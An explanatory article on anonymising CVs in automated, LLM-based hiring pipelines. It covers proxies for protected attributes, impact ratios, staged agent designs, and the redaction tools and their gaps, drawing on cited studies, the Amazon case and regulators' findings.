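# Separating CV collection from assessment and anonymising CVs: what automated hiring pipelines remove and which proxies survive

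## What happens to a CV in automated screening, and what is a proxy?

Automated CV screening uses software to read job applications and decide, or help a recruiter decide, which candidates go forward. A CV (a "résumé" in American usage) sets out a candidate's education, work history and skills. Employers have long used software to search CVs for keywords. Many now also use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text, which can summarise a CV and score it against a job description. Software can discriminate much as a human recruiter can, so some employers and vendors first remove the name and other identifying details from the CV. Some also separate collection from assessment, so that the stage that assesses a candidate never receives the original CV. How much these measures help depends on what the remaining information still reveals about the candidate.

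Figures for how common automated screening is need careful reading. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 source for almost the same share, over 98%, but for companies that use some form of automation in recruitment. That could mean no more than a keyword filter.

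### One application, from upload to shortlist

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a data analyst. She uploads her CV as a PDF to the employer's careers site and types her name, email address and phone number into a form. The site may also ask for her sex and ethnicity so that the employer can monitor its hiring. At this stage, called collection, the employer knows who she is.

Parsing then turns the file into plain text or into labelled fields such as education, employers and skills. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring-software vendor Eightfold, use a parser that also redacts the CV, masking chosen details before assessment. It removes the name, location and phone number, then sorts the rest into sections. From one data scientist's CV it produced a skills list that included Python, Tableau and deep learning. The parser passes both the lists and the masked text to the evaluator,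 the human or machine stage that judges the candidate against the job's requirements, so the evaluator still receives the candidate's own sentences.

New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) applies this requirement to tools that produce a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, but not to a program that only converts a CV from a PDF. A parser that assigns skills to candidates appears to be covered, because the rule lists assigning skills as an example of a tag.

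Assessment can work in at least two ways. An employer can put the CV and the job description into an LLM's instructions and ask for a score. Anzenberg and colleagues asked models to weigh the relevance of past roles, industry background, skills, length and seniority of experience, job titles, and education. Their sample prompt ended with an instruction, in capitals, not to judge anyone on nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status or race. The list did not include age, and the same prompt included an instruction to give recent experience more weight. The other method uses embeddings. A model converts the CV and the job description into long lists of numbers, and the software measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The software ranks the CV that most resembles the job description highest, without asking the model for a judgement.

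Ranking orders the CVs by score, and shortlisting selects those that reach a cutoff. The cutoff can vary widely. Anzenberg and colleagues counted every CV at or above the median score as selected, while Wilson and Caliskan's simulation kept the top 10%. A recruiter then opens the shortlisted CVs and may never open the rest, so an applicant can be ruled out at this point without any human deciding to reject her.

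One company rarely builds the whole pipeline. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources and describe pipelines in which the parser, the ranking algorithm and the cut-off come from different parties. They argue that a parser can be harmless by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranker and threshold. For example, a parser might fail to recognise a foreign university and leave the degree field blank. If the ranker treats the blank as "no degree" and the employer's cut-off excludes everyone without one, the applicant is rejected, even though each supplier could have tested its own part and found nothing wrong.

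### Protected attributes, proxies and a robotics club

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids discrimination on. For US federal employment law, Wilson and Caliskan list race, colour, religion, sex (including gender identity, sexual orientation and pregnancy), national origin, age (40 or over), disability and genetic information. Other countries have their own lists. British law, for example, protects workers of any age.

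A proxy is a detail that is not itself a protected attribute but correlates with one. First names correlate with sex and often with ethnicity, and a graduation year indicates age to within a few years. Wilson and Caliskan also list places, colleges and word choice as proxies. They cite research in which CVs that mentioned a disability-related award did worse than CVs with no award.

Job-irrelevant information is any detail that has no bearing on whether the candidate can do the work. A street address is usually both job-irrelevant and a proxy, but the two categories only partly overlap, which makes anonymising harder. Some irrelevant details don't point to any particular group, and some proxies are excellent evidence of skill.

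Suppose a school-leaver applies for a junior engineering post and writes that she captained the robotics club at a girls' school. The line may be her best evidence that she can build working machines and run a team, but it also discloses her sex. If the software deletes the line, it hides her sex but also removes that evidence. If the software shortens it to "captained a school robotics club", most of the evidence survives, but the shorter line carries a different signal, since such clubs probably draw more boys than girls and need a school with money for parts. If the software leaves the line alone, avoiding sex bias depends on the evaluator giving no weight to the word "girls'".

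Wilson and Caliskan conclude that removing all identifying information is infeasible, and sometimes inadvisable, because such details are often inseparable from achievements that matter to the job. Their argument is persuasive for clubs, awards and colleges, but much less so for names and phone numbers, which are not evidence of skill.

### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

Amazon had a problem similar to the robotics club example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, a team at the company built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. One source said the hope was to put in 100 CVs, get back the top five, and hire those people. The engineers trained their models on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

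By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models were not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Nothing in Dastin's account suggests that the models had a field for the applicant's sex, but words correlated with sex were enough to bias the ratings.

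The engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms they had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways of sorting candidates that could be discriminatory. The team had built 500 models and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms, so other proxies would have been hard to spot. An engineer who saw "women's" in a list of penalised words would recognise the problem at once, but could easily overlook "executed" because it looks like any other verb.

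Besides its sex bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Fairness and privacy

An anonymised CV is a CV with direct identifiers, such as the name and contact details, removed. Employers anonymise CVs for fairness, so that evaluators don't treat a candidate differently because of her group, and for privacy, so that people who have no need to know who she is don't find out. These aims call for removing somewhat different information. A CV that mentions a women's chess club and names no employer may hide the candidate's identity well but not her sex. Another might contain no hint of sex or ethnicity but still identify the candidate by listing a job that only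 one person has ever held.

A redacted CV is often still legally personal data, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about anyone who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. Replacing a name with a code number is pseudonymisation, and the coded file remains personal data for anyone who can reverse the replacement. The employer always can, because it has to invite the successful candidate to an interview. A vendor that receives coded CVs without the key has a better argument that the data are no longer personal in its hands, but the list of employers, job titles and dates will often lead to someone's public profile. Redaction therefore lowers the risk to the candidate but usually leaves the employer's legal duties to her in place.

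### Inference, use and outcome

People who argue about whether anonymising works are often answering different questions. One is whether the protected attribute can still be inferred from what remains in the CV. Researchers measure this as recoverability, which is how accurately a person or a model can guess the attribute from the redacted text. Recoverability is hard to interpret without knowing the make-up of the applicant pool. If 90% of applicants are men, a program that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time without detecting anything. Even after accounting for this, a high score shows only that the redacted CV still contains the information.

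To test whether an evaluator acts on this information, researchers usually compare a counterfactual pair, meaning two CVs with the same qualifications that differ only in a detail signalling group membership. One copy of a CV might list "captain, women's chess club" and the other "captain, men's chess club". Since everything else is identical, any consistent gap in the scores comes from that detail. Wilson and Caliskan, for instance, attached different names to the same CVs. The method tests only the detail the researcher swaps, so finding no gap for names does not show whether schools or hobbies affect the scores. It also works badly where the proxy is itself a qualification. If the researcher replaces a women's college with a mixed one, the two degrees may not be equivalent, so the cause of any gap is unclear.

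The remaining question is whether groups end up with different results. Here the basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates who pass a stage, and the comparison between groups is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If 30 of 100 women pass and 50 of 100 men pass, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. When a tool scores candidates without selecting any, New York's rule instead uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This makes different tools comparable, but an employer who interviews the top 5% may see a very different ratio because the scoring rate compares groups at the median.

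The usual benchmark for the ratio is the US four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal law against job discrimination, and under its rules (EEOC, 2024) a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold. However, the guidelines treat the threshold as a rule of thumb and allow for small numbers and statistical significance. If three of ten women and five of ten men are selected, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting two more women would close the gap. If 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are selected, the ratio is the same, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. The ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If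 90% of one group and 75% of another pass, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold, yet the second group's rejection rate is two and a half times as high.

The stage of measurement also matters. Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies look first at the whole selection process and usually leave the separate steps alone if it shows no adverse impact. New York's audits apply to the tool itself, even if it only screens at an early stage. Sharma and Molamohammadi find that regulations remain unclear on whether compliance means fair rates at screening, at interview or at the final hire.

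The rule is losing its legal basis. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that advises the US government, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the civil rights statute behind them. The objection concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral procedure can break the law through unequal results, even without intent to discriminate. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the professional association for human resources. Before the vote, the National Law Review had reported a planned effective date of January 2027 and an EEOC statement that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. The ratio does not depend on the federal rule, and New York still requires employers to publish it, without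 setting a pass mark.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Anzenberg and colleagues scored about 10,000 real applications after their parser had masked them, and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the lowest impact ratio among racial groups was 0.774. That is an unequal outcome, but it does not by itself show that the model acted on race, because real applicants also differ in experience. Conversely, an evaluator might mark down every mention of a women's club and still have an impact ratio close to 1 if the women in the pool were better qualified. Dastin's sources described models in Amazon's tool that acted on proxies for sex, but the story contains no selection rates, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from it.

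## How is a hiring pipeline split into stages, and what does the split prevent?

The simplest automated screener puts the whole CV and the job description into a single LLM call, which returns a score with a few sentences of explanation. The CV includes the candidate's name, address, hobbies and job dates, and any of these can affect the score. The prompt can tell the model to disregard such details, as Anzenberg and colleagues' prompt does, but the employer has no direct way to confirm that the model did so.

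A staged pipeline uses one LLM call to turn the CV into a hand-off, the text or data that the next stage receives, and a separate call to score that hand-off. Developers usually call each stage an agent, meaning an LLM with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools, though the same underlying model can fill every role. The evaluator's input is what matters for bias and privacy. An evaluator that starts with an empty conversation has only what the developer passes to it. The separation fails if the developer passes on the whole CV or lets the agents share one running conversation, because the evaluator then has the details that the split was meant to withhold.

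### Three designs and what their evaluators receive

Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hiring with LLMs*, built a pipeline of four agents. The extractor turns a CV into labelled fields: the position applied for and its level, the candidate's self-evaluation, skills, work experience (employer, duration and responsibilities), education, and "basic information". The evaluator scores these fields out of ten, with up to four points for work experience, two each for skills and education, and one each for self-evaluation and basic information. Before scoring, the software searches documents the employer has uploaded, such as job requirements or university rankings, and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets an employer change the criteria by uploading a new document.

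The summariser then writes feedback using three sub-agents, which play a chief executive, a chief technology officer and an HR manager. They exchange comments on the candidate's leadership, technical skill and cultural fit. Finally, the score formatter converts the results into a list of numbers, one per category, so that other software can rank the candidates.

Lo and colleagues' evaluator works from the extracted fields, but they do not use the split to hide the candidate's identity. The evaluator awards up to one point for basic information, which on most CVs would include the name and contact details, and perhaps age or nationality. The team removed names and company names from its 105 test CVs beforehand, so it did not test how the pipeline treats a named candidate. The retrieved documents can also reintroduce old hiring patterns. Lo and colleagues derive some criteria from the CVs of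 outstanding past candidates, which is uncomfortably close to how Amazon's engineers trained their tool.

*Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before the pipeline receives any CV. One agent uses the job title and description to write a rubric, often with 12 to 20 criteria, that defines low, medium and high performance on each. Another agent then rates the candidate against the rubric and cites evidence for every rating. Writing the rubric first prevents the model from tailoring the criteria to a candidate whose CV it has not yet received. In the paper's ranking experiment, however, the model revised the rubric in each of 30 rounds, so the criteria changed during the comparisons.

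Besides the CV, the rating agent receives interview transcripts, chat conversations and HR recommendations, and the system can add an analysis of facial expressions from recorded interviews. Yuksel and colleagues describe no step that withholds identifiers. Transcripts and HR recommendations usually contain names and pronouns, so removing the name from the CV would achieve little.

*Exploring AI-Assisted CV Screening*, the documentation for a research prototype at the United Nations University (UNU), gives the most explicit account of what a pipeline withholds. By default, the prototype's parser leaves date of birth, gender and nationality out of the structured profile it produces. The developers also write that the scoring step never sends the candidate's name, email address or phone number to the AI.

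A list of recent fixes further down the same document contradicts this. The evaluator's instructions had always mentioned the full CV text as a supplementary source, but a bug had kept the software from including it. The developers fixed the bug, and the evaluator now receives the raw text alongside the profile. They also acknowledge that nothing redacts names or street addresses from the text before parsing, so the candidate's name now reaches the evaluator unless an undocumented step removes it later.

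UNU's evaluator also receives the candidate's written answers to screening questions, which carry about 45% of the weight at the most demanding setting. According to UNU Campus Computing Centre's project overview, *AI-Assisted CV Screening*, ordinary program code calculates the score, which prevents the LLM from making arithmetic errors. At the three deeper settings, the code combines four component scores: 40% for skills, 35% for matching responsibilities, 20% for education and experience, and 5% for cultural fit. Passing only these four scores to the code doesn't hide anything in the CV from the assessment, because the LLM has already read the CV to produce them. The overview lists bias testing as future work, and UNU does not use the prototype for actual hiring.

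### The guarantee

Information theory has an exact rule for what a hand-off can hide, the data processing inequality. Let A be a protected attribute such as sex, Z the hand-off and S the score. If the evaluator has no information about the candidate except Z, then:

I(A;S) ≤ I(A;Z)

I(A;S), the mutual information between the attribute A and the score S, measures in bits how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the attribute. An evaluator cannot add information about A, so nobody can learn more about a candidate's sex from her score than from the hand-off it was based on. This holds for every evaluator, however capable or biased, which makes it a much stronger assurance than an instruction not to discriminate.

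In a hypothetical pool of 50 women and 50 men, the hand-off records only whether each candidate has at least five years' experience, which 30 of the men and 20 of the women have. Without the hand-off, a guess at a candidate's sex is right half the time. With it, the best strategy is to guess "man" for everyone with five years and "woman" for everyone else, which is right 60 times in 100. The mutual information between the hand-off and sex is about 0.03 bits, where one bit would identify sex with certainty. However the evaluator uses this hand-off, nobody can guess these candidates' sex from the scores with more than 60% accuracy.

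Suppose the evaluator passes everyone with five years' experience. It selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths benchmark. A leak of 0.03 bits is enough to produce that gap. The inequality also has no bearing on whether the job needs five years' experience. It guarantees equal selection rates, apart from chance, only when the hand-off carries no information about the attribute. Such a hand-off would be hard to write for most jobs, since experience, field of study and previous employers usually differ somewhat between groups.

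The condition applies to everything the evaluator receives, including screening answers, file names, search results and anything left over from an earlier conversation. If the evaluator also receives written answers Q, the limit becomes what the two sources reveal together, I(A;Z,Q). The same limit applies to a single call, with the whole CV in place of Z, so a split helps only to the extent that the hand-off reveals less than the CV. A CV with only the name removed may reveal almost as much as the original, and any identifiers that redaction software misses would reveal more.

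### Summaries that reflect a missing name

A short summary passed to the next stage leaves out most of the CV, but if the agent that writes it has received the candidate's name, the name can affect the wording without appearing in the text.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested this with counterfactual pairs, giving six LLMs the same CVs under names typical of Black and White women and men, sometimes adding matching clubs or awards. They compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard, a measure of how favourably a text presents a person. Up to 20% of their statistical tests found a significant difference when the racial signal changed, and about 3% did when the gender signal changed. Mixtral 8x7B, the most sensitive model, averaged almost 17% for race, while Command-R showed no racial differences.

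The 20% figure is a share of tests, not of candidates, so Seshadri and colleagues read too much into it when they sketch a worst case in which 20% of the candidates who pass the ranking stage get a less favourable description. HR staff's preferences supported the measures as a rough guide to what readers notice, but a significant difference in reading time need not hurt anyone. The researchers also did not pass the summaries to an evaluator, so they did not measure the effect on scores.

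In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) followed the summaries through to the score. They built 1,073 synthetic CVs from realistic career histories and standard task descriptions published by the US Department of Labor. They added names that signalled eight combinations of race and sex, then had four models write nearly a million summaries for real job adverts. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the candidate's fit. The summaries were almost perfect as redaction, since 99.6% omitted the first name and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

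The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The fourth sentence changed little on average but occasionally a lot, mainly in the three open models. In one example, Meta's Llama assessed the same candidate for chief executive under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, the sentence mentioned "the ability to direct staff". Under a Black man's name, it listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". A classifier that estimates how far a text presents someone as being in charge, on a scale from 0 to 1, rated the woman's sentence 0.08 and the man's 0.90. Many human readers would see a smaller difference between the two sentences.

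GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma then scored each candidate's fit from one to ten. Gemma also wrote the summaries. The table shows how often the eight versions of one candidate, identical except for the name, received scores at least two points apart.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV itself | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the fourth, evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% |
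| The whole four-sentence summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Judges that received the CV itself scored some racial groups consistently higher than others. Judges that received only the evaluative sentence showed little or no such pattern, but their scores for an individual candidate varied more with the name, which Nghiem and colleagues call symmetric instability. An impact ratio would not detect this problem, because a candidate can gain or lose by her name although no group does better overall. The inequality would not detect it either, because a score can depend heavily on the particular name and still reveal almost nothing about group membership.

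Much of this variation had little to do with the name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply shifted the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also shifted it sharply. The whole summary produced about as much variation as the CV, except where the evaluative sentence was especially unstable. Nghiem and colleagues recommend separating fact extraction from evaluation. In a pipeline, that means a stage that receives the name should pass on only facts, and a stage that hasn't received it should do the evaluation.

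Hiding the name from the summariser would still not make its wording neutral, because the summariser could repeat gendered vocabulary from the candidate's own text. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models write short hiring rationales for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The rationales for the female versions contained more adjectives conveying warmth and fewer conveying agency. Most of the difference was linked to descriptions that the researchers had planted in the CVs, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. The name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect on these measures.

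### Looking the candidate up

A pipeline can also lose its separation after the hand-off, if a later stage goes online to find out who the candidate is. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe a system for a small company that is hiring a Python engineer. Its agents turn the CV, a technical assignment and written or video answers into a structured profile. Before scoring, an agent searches LinkedIn, GitHub, Instagram, Telegram, X and other sites for the candidate's accounts, checks whether her biography is consistent and looks for warning signs. The scoring agent receives the enlarged profile and calculates:

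Score = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk

The employer chooses the weight β. Like the other quantities, β ranges from 0 to 1, so the maximum risk penalty cancels a perfect fit.

Such a search generally needs a name or an account link, and a profile page often adds a photograph. Filatova and colleagues say they use public data mainly to verify claims, not to determine the main score. However, their scoring agent counts GitHub activity as evidence of skill and treats a lack of public evidence as a negative indicator, so a candidate who keeps her accounts private could lose marks for that alone. The video check also covers appearance, including acceptable attire and "non-excessive makeup", a criterion that will mostly affect women.

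The score can now reflect anything the hand-off and the search results reveal together, so even a perfectly anonymous hand-off would guarantee nothing. An employer that wants to verify a degree can do so after scoring, or can have the checking stage return only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Even that reply reveals something about the candidate, since a foreign degree may be harder to confirm than a local one.

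Filatova and colleagues tested the system on 64 applicants and treated an experienced recruiter's decisions as correct. The system picked out 16 of the 21 candidates whom the recruiter would have advanced, and wrongly advanced two of the other 43. They estimated that the system took 1.70 hours per suitable candidate, including technical interviews, compared with 3.33 for the recruiter. They left testing whether it treats genders and ethnicities alike to future work.

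### Has anyone tested the split itself?

A clean test would give one model the same CVs in a single call and through a hand-off, with the same criteria and cut-off, then compare how much names and other group signals changed the scores. None of these teams ran that experiment.

Lo and colleagues compared their pipeline with a single LLM, but only on agreement with HR professionals' scores. For the CVs the professionals placed in the top and bottom 10%, the correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.80 with GPT-4o, and average error fell from 1.26 to 1.05 points. With DeepSeek-V3, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.84 and average error fell from 1.08 to 0.90 points. The pipeline also added retrieved hiring criteria, so better instructions may explain the gain as well as the split does. These results cover only about 21 of the 105 CVs.

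Lo and colleagues' test of the extractor bears more directly on separation. Its results are mixed, although they write that extraction consistently improves agreement. On the same 21 or so CVs, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.81 without the extractor and 0.80 with it. DeepSeek-V3's ordinary correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the candidates, fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

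Yuksel and colleagues report that 87% of their system's ratings fell within one level of a human expert's. On a scale of low, medium and high, only a "low" against a "high" counts as a miss, so a system that rated every candidate "medium" would score 100%. The researchers did not compare the pipeline with a single model call.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared hiring procedures using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 constructed pairs of CVs and job adverts. In the one-call version, the model received both documents and scored the application from the employer's and the candidate's side. In the two-agent version, one agent held the CV and the other held the advert. Neither saw the other's document, so all the evidence had to pass through their conversation.

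The two-agent version advanced more applications than the single call (39.3% against 33.3% with GPT-5.5, and 35.5% against 34.0% with Opus 4.7), but it also rejected some that the single call had passed. Gao and Jiang then lowered the single call's pass mark until both versions passed similar numbers of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, 55 borderline applications passed all three runs of at least one version, and 24 of those did so in both. With Opus 4.7, 12 of 36 did. Repeated runs of the same version agreed much more closely, so the procedure affected which applications passed.

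Gao and Jiang do not attribute these changes to the separation of documents. The two-agent version also used more computation (a median of eight model calls per application in the borderline pool), different decision rules and a preliminary skills filter. They did no demographic analysis and consider their test set unsuitable for claims about fairness. The results also cannot show which version chose better candidates, because the CVs are invented and nobody was hired.

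Nghiem and colleagues' simulation comes closest to testing whether the split reduces bias. The same judges scored both the CV and the nameless one-sentence hand-off, and the racial pattern faded when they had only the hand-off. But the hand-off left out most of the candidate's evidence as well as her name, and deleting the name from the CV and keeping a single call might have worked just as well.

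The better-supported benefits of staged designs are therefore flexibility and traceability. An employer can change the criteria without touching the extractor, and a recruiter can trace a low mark back to the field that caused it. Lo and colleagues overstate the gain in flexibility when they argue that changing a single-call system's scoring logic means retraining the model, since an employer can often just rewrite the prompt. Traceability is more useful for fairness, because if the employer stores what each stage passes to the next, an auditor can search it for names or alter one detail and rerun the evaluator.

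### Over-collection and divided responsibility

Making scoring a separate stage does not limit what data a company collects beforehand. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, carried out consensual audits of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. The audits did not cover generative AI, so they did not test pipelines like Lo and colleagues', but the findings in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) concern data collection, which any pipeline needs.

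The auditors found that some tools collected far more personal information than they needed. Some providers had scraped millions of people's profiles from job networking sites and social media and combined them into databases for recruiters, usually without the candidates' knowledge. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from the application, or from the name alone. The ICO concluded that such guesses are not accurate enough even for monitoring bias, and that providers often made them without a lawful basis.

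Attributes that the software infers about candidates can still reach the evaluator after their CVs are anonymised. A parser might shorten "women's chess club" to "chess club" while the recruiter's search screen offers a "female" filter based on inferred gender. Employers need reliable demographic data to test for bias, but they have to get it by asking candidates, and store the answers where the evaluator cannot access them.

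The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Several concerned who is responsible for the data. UK law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. Several providers had wrongly described themselves as processors, and some tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts. The ICO considers a provider a controller if it uses one employer's candidate data to develop a central model for all its customers.

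The ICO tells recruiters to give processors explicit written instructions, including the data fields required and the output they want. In a staged pipeline, that list of fields could define what passes from one stage to the next, and the employer could check it against what the evaluator receives. Checking is harder when several vendors are involved. Suppose one company's parser omits the name from its profile but attaches the original file, called "jane-doe-cv", and another company's ranker processes everything attached. The parser company can show that its profile contains no name, and the ranker company can show that it never asked for one, but the employer may have seen neither the profile nor the request.

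Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party would see enough of a hiring system with several suppliers to audit it, even if all the suppliers cooperated. New York's law puts every duty on the employer, and vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports. The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the supplier of a hiring system and the employer that uses it.

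Yearly audits also work poorly for these systems, because suppliers update parsers and employers adjust cut-offs throughout the year. UNU's developers changed what their evaluator received with one bug fix, but left the assurance about names elsewhere in the same document. An employer relying on that assurance would have to inspect the evaluator's input to discover the change.

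## How does software redact a CV, and what does it miss?

To anonymise a CV, a program first has to find the identifying details in it. Most redaction tools use fixed patterns, name recognition or an LLM, and many combine them.

### Patterns, name recognition and LLMs

Email addresses and phone numbers have a predictable form, so software can find them with regular expressions, or regexes, which describe patterns of characters. A regex for an email address matches some letters or digits, an @ sign and a domain name. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, wrote seven patterns for American CVs, covering details such as phone numbers, street addresses and profile links. Their date-of-birth pattern replaces a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth". This leaves employment dates in place but would miss "born 17 April 1991".

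Names have no fixed form, but the candidate's own name is fairly easy to find because the employer has it from the application form and the software can search the CV for it. Yashwant and colleagues call this the known-entity rule. It doesn't help with the names of referees or former managers, which the employer doesn't have in advance.

Named-entity recognition (NER) fills that gap by using the surrounding words to label parts of a text as people, places or organisations. Presidio, a free redaction toolkit from Microsoft, combines NER with patterns. NER has trouble recognising names that are also ordinary words or places, such as May, Jordan and Brown, the examples in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025). It also mistakes ordinary words for names. The model that Yashwant and colleagues used labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment, as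 a person, so they had to add a list of words never to treat as names.

The newest method is to ask an LLM to return the text with identifying details masked, which *A comparative analysis, enhancement and evaluation of text anonymization* (Manzanares-Salor and Sánchez, 2026) evaluates. The developer can describe in plain language what to remove, without writing a separate rule for every format. But because the LLM writes out the whole text again, it may change other parts by mistake.

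In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe a check for unintended edits that they built into bc2, a tool for prosecutors in California. State law requires these prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with race-related details removed. The software rejects the LLM's output if more than 10% of the characters differ from the original, not counting the expected redactions. In a 3,000-character CV, that limit would allow about 300 changed characters, enough to alter a job title and several dates, so a hiring tool would need a stricter one.

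### Deleting identifiers or extracting qualifications

All these methods can be used in either a deletion tool, which removes listed items such as names and addresses and keeps the rest of the CV, or an extraction tool, which keeps listed items such as skills and job titles and discards the rest. Anzenberg and colleagues masked their real applications by deletion.

When software fails to recognise a detail, or nobody thought to list it, a deletion tool passes it to the evaluator and an extraction tool leaves it out. Deletion errors therefore mostly reveal information that was meant to be hidden, while extraction errors mostly deny the candidate credit for something she has done. Deletion tools can also remove too much, as the pallet jack example shows, and extraction tools that copy whole sentences can let identifying details through.

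Some systems fall in between. *JobResQA* (2026), a set of CVs and job adverts for testing how well LLMs answer questions about them, used a model to find entities such as contact details, employers, education and languages, then replaced all of them except job titles and skills with placeholders. This resembles extraction, but any name the model misses stays in the text. The paper also lists the bias each kind of detail might introduce. For example, company names can lead an evaluator to favour candidates from prestigious employers.

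### One CV, redacted both ways

The invented candidate below, An Pham, is applying for a job as a data analyst. The middle column follows the deletion rules that Yashwant and colleagues used, but with British phone formats. As they did, it keeps the city and employers, because these help in assessing the candidate and a city alone does not identify anyone. The right-hand column keeps only job titles, time in each job, skills, languages and qualifications. Bold marks surviving clues to a protected attribute.

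| Original CV | Listed identifiers deleted | Only listed fields kept |
|---|---|---|
| An Pham, 14 Calder Street, Leeds | PERSON 1, ADDRESS 1, **Leeds** | |
| an.pham@example.com, 07700 900123 | EMAIL 1, PHONE 1 | |
| An analyst with eight years' experience, back at work since my daughter started nursery | **PERSON 2** analyst with eight years' experience, **back at work since my daughter started nursery** | |
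| Data analyst, Northgate Housing, 2021 to now. Built rent-arrears dashboards in Python and SQL | Data analyst, Northgate Housing, **2021 to now**. Built rent-arrears dashboards in Python and SQL | Data analyst, 5 years. Python, SQL |
| Reporting analyst, Airedale Water, 2015 to 2018. Cut monthly reporting from five days to two | Reporting analyst, Airedale Water, **2015 to 2018**. Cut monthly reporting from five days to two | Reporting analyst, 3 years |
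| BSc Mathematics, 2014 | BSc Mathematics, **2014** | BSc Mathematics |
| Beck Hill Girls' School, A-levels, 2011 | Beck Hill **Girls' School**, A-levels, **2011** | A-levels |
| Languages: English, Vietnamese (native) | English, **Vietnamese (native)** | English, **Vietnamese** |
| Treasurer, Vietnamese Students' Society | Treasurer, **Vietnamese Students' Society** | |
| Volunteer bookkeeper, Buddhist temple food bank | Volunteer bookkeeper, **Buddhist temple** food bank | |
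| Referee: Ruth Hargreaves, head of data. "She rebuilt our reporting" | Referee: PERSON 3, head of data. "**She** rebuilt our reporting" | |

The deletion tool has done almost everything its developers asked, yet the evaluator can still tell that the candidate is a woman of about 33, probably Vietnamese and perhaps Buddhist, with a child and a three-year career break. This result is typical. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that redacted CVs usually still list languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which can act as proxies.

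The tool also replaces the ordinary word "An" at the start of her personal statement because it matches her first name. The known-entity rule searches for every part of the name that is at least two letters long and ignores capitals. Anyone who reads "PERSON 2 analyst" can guess the missing word, and therefore her first name.

The extraction tool leaves little besides her Vietnamese to show who she is. It also drops her best evidence, the shorter reporting cycle, along with her bookkeeping, her work as treasurer and the referee's praise, so she looks like any other analyst with eight years' experience who knows Python and SQL. If the job doesn't need Vietnamese, the employer can remove languages from the fields the tool extracts, whereas a deletion tool would also have to find the mention of the society.

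### How much the tools miss

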